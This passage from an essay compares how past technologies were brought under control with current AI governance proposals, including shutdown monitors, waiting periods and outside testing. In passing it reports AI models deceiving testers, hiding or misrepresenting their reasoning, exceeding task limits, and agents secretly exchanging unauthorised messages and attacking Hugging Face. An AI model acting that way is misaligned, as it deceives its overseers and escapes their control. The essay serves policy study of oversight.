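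Model output also stops if the central system breaks down. The officers who controlled nuclear weapons could not accept a safeguard like that because they feared being unable to fire in a war. OpenAI can make stopping the default because it loses only some computing time when it stops a model by mistake.

Stopping the model is the fastest part of the response, at 35 seconds. In August OpenAI aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting suspicious activity. Staff then had another 30 minutes to establish that the alert was false, and were expected to pause the work if they could not. The whole response would take about an hour, a great improvement on nine days. But it depends on the monitors detecting the activity, and stopping a model does not retrieve data it has already copied elsewhere.

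### A shelved model and a delayed one

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). In tests, the model had deceived people more often than earlier models and was more likely to exceed the limits of its task. This is among the best evidence that a developer will stop a release because of its own test results, since OpenAI gave up a major product it had expected to launch within weeks. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so the decision delayed OpenAI by a month or two.

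At the end of November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company used the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. No incident had prompted the delay, whereas most of the other precautions in these cases followed an accident or a discovery. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

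These interruptions are short by older standards. Biologists held back their recombinant DNA experiments for about seven months, and the FAA grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months. A fair comparison would consider how much changed during each interruption, and AI models change much faster than aircraft do. But competition limited how long each company was willing to wait, because its rivals could keep working.

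### Keeping the strongest models inside

Anthropic and OpenAI now have models far more powerful than those they sell. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believe the strongest can be released safely. The report is based on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the debate. Some employees want to keep future frontier models for use inside the companies, which could still sell products based on them for fields such as science and mathematics. Others want the companies to stop training new models.

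Using a model only internally keeps it away from criminals and exposes fewer people to its faults. But an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The Hugging Face incident supports this, since the model mainly responsible was internal. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company's new safety requirements could slow releases.

An unreleased model can also do a lot of work inside a company. In August Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company called it one of many exploratory versions that it never meant to release. If such a model writes code or training material for its successors, its faults could pass into models that reach the public. Anthropic has since said that it will try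 waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Two weeks is little time for testing, but it gives the company a chance to observe the model before using it in that research.

The main drawback of keeping a model internal is that fewer people can notice what is wrong with it. ChatGPT's users recognised the flattery in GPT-4o within days, after the company's own tests had missed it. The staff's tests may also become less informative. Researchers often read a model's written reasoning to check what it is doing, but Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it. If so, a good test result could mean either that the model is safe or that it has misled the testers. The sources are anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell how often this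 happens.

### Who made the decisions

| Action | Smaller step first? | Reversible? | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 release, 2019 | Yes, smaller versions | No | OpenAI |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Yes, a trial on some users | Yes, in about a day | OpenAI, after users complained |
| GPT-4o removal, August 2025 | No | Yes, within a week | OpenAI, under pressure from subscribers |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Yes, selected organisations | Yes, by ending access | Anthropic |
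| OpenAI's training pauses, 2026 | Smaller runs before the largest | Yes | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Tests before release | Yes, OpenAI could still release it | OpenAI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro weights, November 2026 | Yes, 12 days without public weights | No | Moonshot |

A company made each of these decisions. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the result. OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to end each pause, whereas Boeing could not return the 737 MAX to service until the FAA agreed.

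In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI with taking its duty seriously but argues that a private company should not decide whether the public gets a potentially dangerous product. The argument applies equally to a decision to release. The same internal process could have approved GPT-6.1 Astra, and the public might never have known how it had scored.

The American government has intervened occasionally. Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati report in *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model* that it asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 because of security concerns, and that the industry is increasingly confused about what officials want to review. Investors and executives complained to Axios that they wanted settled rules instead of case-by-case decisions (*AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026). One founder warned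 that companies might train their models to do well on whatever test the rules adopted. In September, while OpenAI's training was suspended, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

Amodei has promised to give independent evaluators such as METR continuing access to Anthropic's work, similar to what employees have. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Outsiders could then learn of problems sooner than in the Medicare case, where it took at least two months. Like the National Transportation Safety Board, the evaluators could only investigate and recommend. The board can ask the FAA to ground an aircraft, but no American agency has clear authority to take an AI model out of use.

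## What the controlled technologies had in common

The seven cases differ in who can withdraw the technology, how bad its mistakes can be, how soon they come to light and how much the technology changes between versions. In the table, "worst error" means the greatest harm that a mistake has caused or that informed people feared.

| Case | Worst error | Feedback lag | Design stability | Ease of withdrawal | Chokepoints | Independent oversight | Outcome |
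|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil aviation | Hundreds of deaths | Days to months | High | Easy, one type at a time | Few manufacturers | Strong, with lapses | Under control |
| Nuclear power | Thousands of eventual deaths, abandoned towns | Hours for meltdowns, decades for cancers | Low | Possible but expensive | Few manufacturers | Weak at first, then stronger | Mostly under control |
| Nuclear weapons | Possible end of civilisation | Minutes, but too late to correct | Low in early years | Very hard | Enriched uranium, plutonium | Mostly for countries without the bomb | Nine owners, no use in war since 1945 |
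| Recombinant DNA | A feared epidemic | Months to a few years, through tests | High | Easy for weakened bacteria | Research grants | Partial | Under control |
| Leaded petrol and CFCs | Lasting harm to millions | 55 to 56 years | High | Affordable, but effects persist | Very few producers | Weak until the 1970s | Out of control for decades |
| Driverless cars | A few deaths so far | Seconds to weeks | Low | Easy | Few operators | State permits, company data | Under control so far |
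| General-purpose AI models | Limited so far, future disputed | Days to months, unknown for slow harms | Very low | Easy if closed, impossible if open-weight | Few leading developers, advanced chips | Mostly voluntary | Undecided |

Some of these entries are debatable. Nuclear power counts as mostly under control because governments have learned of its accidents and closed reactors, sometimes all the reactors in a country. The Soviet nuclear industry before Chernobyl would not qualify, because its designers knew about the fault in the control rods and did not fix it. For nuclear weapons, the last column gives only the record, because 81 years without a nuclear attack could be due to good controls or to luck.

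A closed AI model is easy to withdraw only in the sense that its developer can stop running it. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that once a company has trained a dangerous model, it would be prohibitively difficult for outsiders to verify that the company had deleted every copy. To contain the model, governments would then have to monitor all the hardware that could run it, which is much harder than restricting training.

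### Conditions that recur

In aviation, recombinant DNA research and driverless cars, people noticed mistakes quickly or researchers could test for them under containment. People outside the company or laboratory could also check at least some of the evidence. Leaded petrol and CFCs produced no early evidence of harm to the wider public, and for decades hardly anyone independent looked for it.

Design stability is a poorer guide. The lead additive hardly changed in seven decades, while the software in driverless cars changes all the time. Evidence about an old version of a stable product still applies to the new one, but it only helps if somebody collects it.

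Chokepoints also existed both where control succeeded and where it failed. Leaded petrol long depended on a single seller of the additive, so the American government could have stopped it easily, but it had no strong reason to try. Chokepoints matter more when people can't safely learn from mistakes, as with nuclear weapons.

In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) compared nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and found that physical things are much easier to control than software or knowledge. American limits on exporting encryption software probably slowed its spread, but determined users still got it. The limits also led manufacturers to support deliberately weak "export-grade" encryption, which contributed to security flaws that researchers were still finding in 2023.

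Genetic engineering shows how control can weaken as a technology becomes easier to use. The biologists who called for a pause in 1974 had some control over the research because they had supplied many of the plasmids that other laboratories needed. Later biologists had no similar control over gene editing. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first babies with edited genomes. The work violated Chinese regulations, and according to Vermeer, other researchers had known about it and had not stopped it.

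### Slowness and its rivals

Slow introduction was neither sufficient nor necessary for controlling a technology. Leaded petrol and CFCs were introduced slowly, yet they are not among the successes. Recombinant DNA is not among the failures, even though biologists went from a moratorium to millions of recombinant strains in about nine years.

Slowness also cannot make up for a very long feedback lag. Suppose a regulator in 1923 had allowed leaded petrol in one city and waited for clear evidence before allowing it anywhere else. With a lag of 56 years, the regulator would have had to wait until 1979. Hardly any government would restrict a popular and apparently harmless product for that long, so it is more practical to look for the harm sooner.

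Visible accidents explain much of why these technologies were controlled and others weren't. A plane crash makes the news the same day, whereas parents couldn't see lead lowering their children's test scores. But biologists brought recombinant DNA under control without any accident. Visible accidents can also provoke bad decisions, such as closing sound reactors while coal plants keep running.

A commercial interest in safety also helps, though it largely depends on customers noticing the harm. Aircraft makers wanted federal rules in the 1920s because crashes were frightening off their customers. Drivers did not notice what leaded petrol was doing to them, so the seller lost little business by ignoring the danger.

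Having few producers explains less. The Breakthrough Institute's *Wide-Body Aircraft* notes that the aircraft and reactor industries both have high entry costs, limited competition, state support and gradual innovation. Aviation has been far more successful commercially, so these shared features cannot account for the difference. "Gradual" is also a poor description of the reactor orders of the 1960s. The report calls consolidation a key factor in the success of new aircraft designs, but says it worked only because governments supported the manufacturers. It also notes that aircraft manufacturers learned from assembly-line production, and concludes that reactors need to become much smaller.

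The fairest test of whether small steps help is to compare airliners, because their crashes are all visible, their customers are all nervous, and they come from the same small group of manufacturers. Concorde and the 737 MAX both had important features with little or no prior use in airline service, and both had higher accident rates than more conventional jets. This suggests that small steps help, but the comparison depends on three crashes, and poor supervision of Boeing contributed to two of them.

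### Few cases, chosen with hindsight

Seven cases are too few to separate the effects of six conditions. Without nuclear weapons and AI models, whose outcomes are unclear, only five remain. If a coin toss had decided whether each condition was present in each case, any one condition would have a 1 in 32 chance of matching all five outcomes. The chance that at least one of the six would match would be 1 − (31/32)⁶, or about 17%. The real chance of a false match is higher, because someone has to decide whether an entry such as "partial" counts as a yes or a no. Only one of the five rows describes a failure, and the same engineer led the invention of both products in it.

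Reading more studies adds few new cases. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reviews 43 works that use nuclear technology to draw lessons for AI, but they all depend on the same history. Vermeer picked four technologies mainly because influential people were already proposing to copy how governments had handled them. That choice makes sense for examining popular proposals, but it cannot show how often attempts at control succeed.

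Hindsight also causes survivorship bias, the mistake of treating the cases that survived as typical of all cases. Suppose people introduce 80 dangerous technologies slowly and 20 quickly. Half of each group stays under control, so speed makes no difference. A historian who studies only the 50 successes will find that 40 of them spread slowly, and may conclude that slowness works. The historian would miss that 40 of the 50 failures also spread slowly.

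### Errors that nobody could record

Most of the seven technologies could not have ended civilisation, whatever mistakes people made, so their records contain no evidence about mistakes that large. Nuclear weapons perhaps could have, but if they had, nobody would be left to compare the cases. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) ignores this survivorship bias in its records of wars before 1960, when there was almost no chance of a conflict affecting all of mankind, but notes that the risk has since risen considerably.

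*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (Ćirković, 2007) illustrates the bias with a natural disaster, such as a giant volcanic eruption. The disaster has a 50% chance of happening, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 such planets, the disaster would strike 500, and people would survive on 50 of them. People would also be alive on the 500 planets that escaped, so only 50 of the 550 surviving populations, about 9%, would find the disaster in their past. If they took 9% as the risk, they would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

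*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) concludes that historical records systematically understate the frequency of disasters that would leave no observers. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) disagrees. The example with 1,000 planets fixes the risk at 50%, but real people do not know the risk, and their survival is evidence that it is low.

Suppose the chance of a disaster that kills everyone is either 50% or 5%, and both seem equally likely at first. If there were 1,000 planets at each risk level, people would find no disaster in their past on 500 of the high-risk planets and 950 of the low-risk ones. Those people should therefore think 5% is nearly twice as likely as 50%. An observer on Mars, who would have been alive either way, should reach the same conclusion from the same record, so people's inability to observe their own extinction creates no extra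 error.

Thomas has the better argument, but it offers little reassurance about new technologies. It requires a long record, and nuclear weapons have existed for only 81 years. It also doesn't correct for ordinary survivorship bias. In one of Thomas's examples, a researcher seeks out ten people who have reached 100 on a Mediterranean diet. None of them has had a fatal heart attack, but this is almost no evidence about the diet, because the researcher would have picked survivors whether or not the diet worked. If the researcher had chosen the ten when they were young, their long lives would be good evidence. People who study aviation because it became safe make the same mistake as the researcher who sought out centenarians.

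### Technologies that people left alone

Some researchers have instead listed technologies that people could have pursued but did not. Matthijs Maas, then at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, compiled about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment. He rated how strong the restraint was in each case and how well it might transfer to advanced AI. He calls the ratings subjective and says many cases need much more investigation.

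His 2022 Verfassungsblog essay on the project, *Paths Untaken*, gives examples. For centuries people in England did not build mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up "death dust", a weapon meant to spread radioactive material. Governments considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

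Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is, because a weapon that nobody built leaves few records and historians tend to assume it would not have worked. This is plausible, but the shortage of records also makes the true number of cases impossible to check. The reasons for restraint range from cost to bureaucratic infighting. He finds real concern about risk, treaties, reputation or public pressure in only a few cases.

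AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, examined three cases in more depth. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looked for situations in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. The researchers brainstormed, asked colleagues and searched related work for candidates, then chose promising ones. This method can show that restraint happens, but not how often people give in to the temptation.

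The first case was geoengineering by spraying particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the Earth. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that this would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. Those benefits are speculative, since nobody has tried it.

For years climate scientists treated solar geoengineering as taboo and published only one or two papers on it a year. The ozone chemist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo in 2006, and by 2009 scientists were publishing more than 50 papers a year. According to the 2023 study, researchers have proposed two outdoor experiments since 2010, and opponents prevented both. One common objection is that nobody has shown the method to be safe, but the evidence is missing partly because opponents have blocked the experiments. Regulators of recombinant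 DNA avoided this problem by letting scientists continue their research under containment.

AI Impacts' study of nuclear power compares countries. France gets about 70% of its electricity from reactors. Italy had closed all four of its reactors by 1990, after a referendum that followed Chernobyl. In 2011, 94% of Italian voters rejected a plan to build new ones. Both countries had access to much the same technology, so politics must explain a large part of the difference.

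The third case was human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* suggests that such trials might have brought covid vaccines more than a month sooner and saved many thousands of lives. That estimate is uncertain because developers would still have needed large trials to detect rare side effects. Nobody ran a challenge trial for a covid vaccine until regulators had approved several by the usual route. AI Impacts blames the delay on the incentives of ethics boards, which face criticism if a volunteer dies but not if patients die while waiting for a vaccine.

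A longer list, AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, includes CFCs since 1985 as a plausible case of restraint that the group has not investigated. CFCs count as a success if the case starts in 1985, because governments gave up a useful product, but not if it starts in 1930, because governments noticed the harm far too late.

### Restraint or lack of profit

Critics can object that people dropped many of these technologies because they did not work or were unprofitable. Maas suggests that early electric cars lost to petrol cars because buyers thought petrol cars more masculine and wanted to go touring. Weak batteries are a simpler explanation. "Death dust" may also have been a poor weapon, in which case people lost very little by giving it up.

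Nuclear power is harder to dismiss as an example of restraint. *let go of the nuclear retrofuture* attributes its decline to the enormous improvement in solar power and batteries since 1980. That helps explain why companies build few reactors now, but not why Italy closed working ones by 1990, when solar power was still very expensive. Restraint can also raise costs, because manufacturers that build few reactors have little chance to learn how to build them cheaply. AI Impacts puts construction costs in South Korea at about a quarter of those in the United States, which suggests that reactors don't have to be as expensive as American ones.

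One way to tell whether restraint or lack of profit held a technology back is to check whether anyone else used it successfully. France's reactors show that nuclear power worked, even though Italy gave it up. No country has deployed stratospheric geoengineering on a large scale, so it might have disappointed anyone who tried it.

A technology can also be valuable to society without tempting any particular company or government. Selling vaccines a month sooner would have saved lives, but it might not have earned Pfizer much more. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation. It expects AI developers to keep more of the value they create than builders of reactors or geoengineering systems could, which would make AI harder to resist.

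## Whether the lessons apply to AI

The dispute over whether these lessons apply to AI is partly about whether the speed of adoption or the speed of improvement matters more. Hospitals, courts and factories adopt AI slowly, so some researchers expect society to have decades to adjust, as it had with electricity. AI companies improve their models quickly, so others expect that regulators will never get the years of service experience that made airliners safe. Both observations can be true, and their implications depend on whether AI does its worst harm through ordinary use or earlier, while developers are still training and testing it.

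### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the old lessons apply to AI. They call AI "normal" because they think people can keep it under control as a tool, without drastic measures, and that its effects will take decades to spread. They don't mean that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

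Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing better AI methods, developing useful products, and getting people to adopt those products. Methods can improve suddenly, but product development and adoption are slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous. In earlier work, they listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most used simple statistical techniques that are decades old, largely because complex models fail in ways that testers don't foresee.

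One of their examples is a hospital tool from the software company Epic that was meant to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis, so in the tests it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

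Learning from real use is also slow when errors hurt people. The program AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. Driverless cars also improve through practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because developers could safely expand the driving only a little at a time. Having to reorganize work can also cause delays. Factories needed nearly 40 years to benefit much from electricity because their owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around it.

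Early surveys of AI use fit this pattern. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are now old, but more recently the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI is much more dangerous than Narayanan and Kapoor do, agreed with them that AI had not yet disrupted the economy. Growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that seemed vulnerable.

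The weakest step in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is their claim that the risks of AI, like its benefits, arise mainly when people deploy it, so the speed of progress in methods hardly matters. The models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in testing at OpenAI. A hospital could spend ten years deciding whether to adopt a model and still be attacked by an unreleased one.

Narayanan (2026) later qualified the theory in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine-learning researchers in Seoul in July. He said it holds unless there is a sharp break with the past, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the making of better AI. He takes that possibility seriously but doubts that any laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work. This is a good answer to fears about jobs, because employers would still need time to reorganise,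 but a much weaker one to fears about losing control of AI, which could happen before any employer had reorganised.

### Resilience or restriction

In a 2026 reply to Thompson, also published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker can misuse AI without waiting for slow organisations to adopt it. Their answer to misuse is resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They prefer this to nonproliferation, by which they mean keeping dangerous AI out of most people's hands.

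Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is computer security. When worms began to spread across the internet, governments did not restrict access to computers. Companies paid people to report flaws, tested software automatically and distributed fixes faster. For years, free tools have found far more flaws than any person could, and defenders have gained more from these tools than attackers have, because defenders have better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was rough and that 15-year-olds could bring down major websites.

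An attacker who gets instructions for a biological weapon from an AI model still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. These controls help whether or not the attacker's plan came from AI.

Restricting AI models burdens companies and users who have done no harm, and may need constant tightening. If rivals can match the best models within months, a government that wants to keep an ability scarce must restrict open-weight models, then paid access to closed ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. Kapoor and Narayanan recall a bill that Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. Its first draft would have made it a crime to put bomb-making instructions on the internet, but Congress eventually passed a much narrower version.

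Resilience helps even against threats that nobody predicted. But it takes time and money, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the American government has provided little of either. Schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended. Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that a short restriction can help if defenders use the time, as the early users of Mythos Preview were supposed to do. Their main disagreement is therefore with people who want to keep powerful AI scarce for years.

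### An error that nobody can correct

Resilience depends on people surviving a disaster and still being able to respond. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that this condition fails for a disaster that would kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. People usually deal with danger by seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it, but after such a disaster nobody could use the lesson. Wars, epidemics and industrial accidents have always left survivors, so human institutions have no practice with anything worse. Bostrom concluded that people must foresee such threats and pay to prevent them without any experience to learn from.

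He gave the first atomic test as an early case. Some physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They could not safely test this, so they relied on calculations indicating that it would not happen. Collingridge thought this kind of prediction hopeless for new technologies, but it worked here because physicists understood the reactions involved. Nobody has a comparable theory of how an AI model will behave after training.

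Bostrom's argument needs two more premises to apply to AI. One is that an AI error could be final. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. That would be a terrible accident, but people could recover from it. A final error would require AI that could stop people from ever regaining control, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider the usual idea of such a superintelligence incoherent.

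The other premise is that smaller errors would not give enough warning. AI companies had many minor incidents in 2026. These could serve as warnings, as single engine failures do in aviation, if stronger models fail in similar ways.

Minor incidents with AI may not be useful warnings about later systems. Amodei thinks it would have made little sense to slow AI down in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He compares studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, and calls today's models a gold mine of insight. His argument also supports a conclusion he does not draw. If researchers could learn so little about the models of 2026 from those of 2023, they may learn little about much stronger successors from today's. Testers cannot practice catching deception, for example, on a model that is unable to deceive them. Minor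 incidents are useful warnings only if researchers understand each generation before the next one differs too much from it.

### Twice the old pace

METR, an independent evaluator, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 trying to measure how fast the company's models were improving. METR estimated that they were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

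Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an estimate based mainly on an index that combines many tests. Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the tests give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

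METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and AI may be improving more slowly at messier work.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found that progress has sped up, with strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures of ability it tested. Two straight lines fitted those three measures best, which suggests that the pace rose once, apparently when developers began to train models to reason step by step, rather than continuing to rise. If AI were already driving a runaway process, a curve that kept steepening should eventually fit better.

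Outsiders cannot properly check METR's estimate. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Publishing evidence that would let the public judge the danger could therefore increase that danger. Measurement is also becoming harder, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a study of public models by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026).

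METR also reviewed what Anthropic had said in August about the risk from automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks after 15 July. If Anthropic was progressing at twice its earlier pace, it would have made as much progress in those 16 weeks as it previously made in 32.

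This is consistent with the evidence of slow adoption, since Anthropic can double its pace while most offices barely change how they work. But slow adoption in offices doesn't give overseers more time to examine the models inside AI companies. Many models are now superseded in less time than METR's review took.

### A regulator like the FAA

In June 2026 Amodei proposed that the United States regulate AI roughly as it regulates aircraft. *Policy on the AI Exponential* cites Collingridge's dilemma to explain why Anthropic had previously asked for little more than transparency. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the harms would take, so detailed rules would probably have missed them. Amodei thought the dangers had become clear enough for binding regulation, particularly since Mythos Preview had shown how well a model could attack software.

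Under the proposal, a qualified third party would have to test any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could bring on the other dangers sooner. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Developers would also have to protect their models from theft and report serious incidents promptly.

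This would give an American agency something like the FAA's power to ground an aircraft. No order could recall open-weight models, so the decision before release would matter most for them.

Timing is a larger problem. The FAA takes several years to certify a new airliner, and airlines then fly it for decades. An AI regulator that took even one year would often be approving a model that its developer had already replaced. To keep up, a regulator would have to decide within weeks, mostly from tests, without the long service record that Downer thinks the FAA really relies on. The FAA-style powers in Amodei's proposal would be less effective without that evidence.

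The June version also focused on release. In November, after the summer's incidents, Amodei said the government should also be able to block training and use inside a company. He accepts that the comparison with aircraft may not last. If AI comes to threaten humanity as a whole, he expects it to need stricter controls, closer to those on nuclear materials.

### A wait before the next step

In his September essay, Amodei called for pacing, which means limiting how fast AI capabilities grow so that testing and safeguards can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned this into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable.

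The speed limit is the most specific attempt to create the conditions for learning. After training a much more capable model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Staff would use the time to study the model, as gradual deployment is supposed to allow.

Ninety days is a very short trial by aviation's standards. Airlines normally had to fly twin-engine jets for a year at one distance limit before they could move to the next. The first Comet broke up in a storm about a year after the type entered service, and the 737 MAX carried passengers for 17 months before its first crash. A 90-day trial would probably have missed both faults.

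Calendar time is a crude measure, though, because a company can run far more copies of a model than an airline can fly aircraft. Suppose staff watch a new model carry out 100,000 tasks a day for 60 days and find no serious failure in those 6 million tasks. They can be 95% confident that it fails seriously less than about once in 2 million tasks. But if customers later give it 10 million tasks a day, it could still fail seriously about five times a day. The calculation also holds only if staff recognise every failure and the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

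In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's own alarm came 68 days after its agents first exchanged unauthorised messages. A 60-day wait would have ended before the alarm, and a 90-day wait would have left about three weeks to respond. Faster monitoring would be a less burdensome way to improve the odds of responding in time than a longer wait.

### How much time the wait would buy

Researchers have estimated how far the proposal would delay more dangerous AI. The day after Amodei's essay, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published projections of when AI might fully automate AI research and when it might do nearly all white-collar work, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

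| Length of wait | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The delays are fairly short because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If the new model would make research 20% faster, researchers would get as much done in 60 days with the old model as in 50 days with the new one, so a 60-day wait would set research back by only 10 days. The total delay grows because the rule applies again to each new model.

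Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock point out that a 60-day wait would provide far less time than that. At the ratio they found, even one extra year would require a wait of nearly six months for each model.

Both sets of results come from the AI Futures Project's model, so they are not independent. Lifland also stresses that his figures are medians of very wide ranges. In the model, AI also advances rapidly to superintelligence, which Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect. If they are right, companies would lose less by waiting, because AI would contribute less to developing the next AI model.

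### Too weak or too costly

Anthropic's own trial waiting period is only 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes the gap between that and Amodei's recommendation as a sign of pressure from competitors and investors. Anthropic had listed its shares that month.

Several critics find even the longer wait far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic's promise to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. He thinks the driver should stop. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that careful management can make the risk acceptable, but he supports much of the proposed legislation. He particularly agrees that states should remain free to pass stricter laws and that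 companies should still be liable for harm caused by their carelessness.

Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. He thinks it would take many years to learn how to build superintelligent AI safely, and the United States is not many years ahead. If China refused a deal, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing its lead.

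Rivalry with China is also the usual objection to any slowdown. Amodei argues that authoritarian governments must not build powerful AI first, and he wants to combine talks with strict limits on chip exports. Mowshowitz agrees that the American lead leaves room for reasonable precautions. This is plausible for a delay of a few months but much less so for one of several years, which would need an agreement that let each side check the other's compliance.

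Anthropic has raised the idea of a global mechanism to slow or pause AI and, according to Scientific American, suggested treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. Inspectors could count those missiles and watch the two superpowers destroy them, but would find it much harder to tell whether a data centre is training a forbidden model or serving ordinary customers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* accepts the warning but argues that the company understated how hard control would be. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think Anthropic genuinely wanted to slow down.

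Other critics suspect regulatory capture, where regulation serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of seeking this. A test that cost $20 million would be a minor expense for Anthropic but could ruin a small competitor. His threshold based on computing weakens the objection because it would exempt most small developers. However, it would still cover the makers of the largest open-weight models, who compete with Anthropic most directly.

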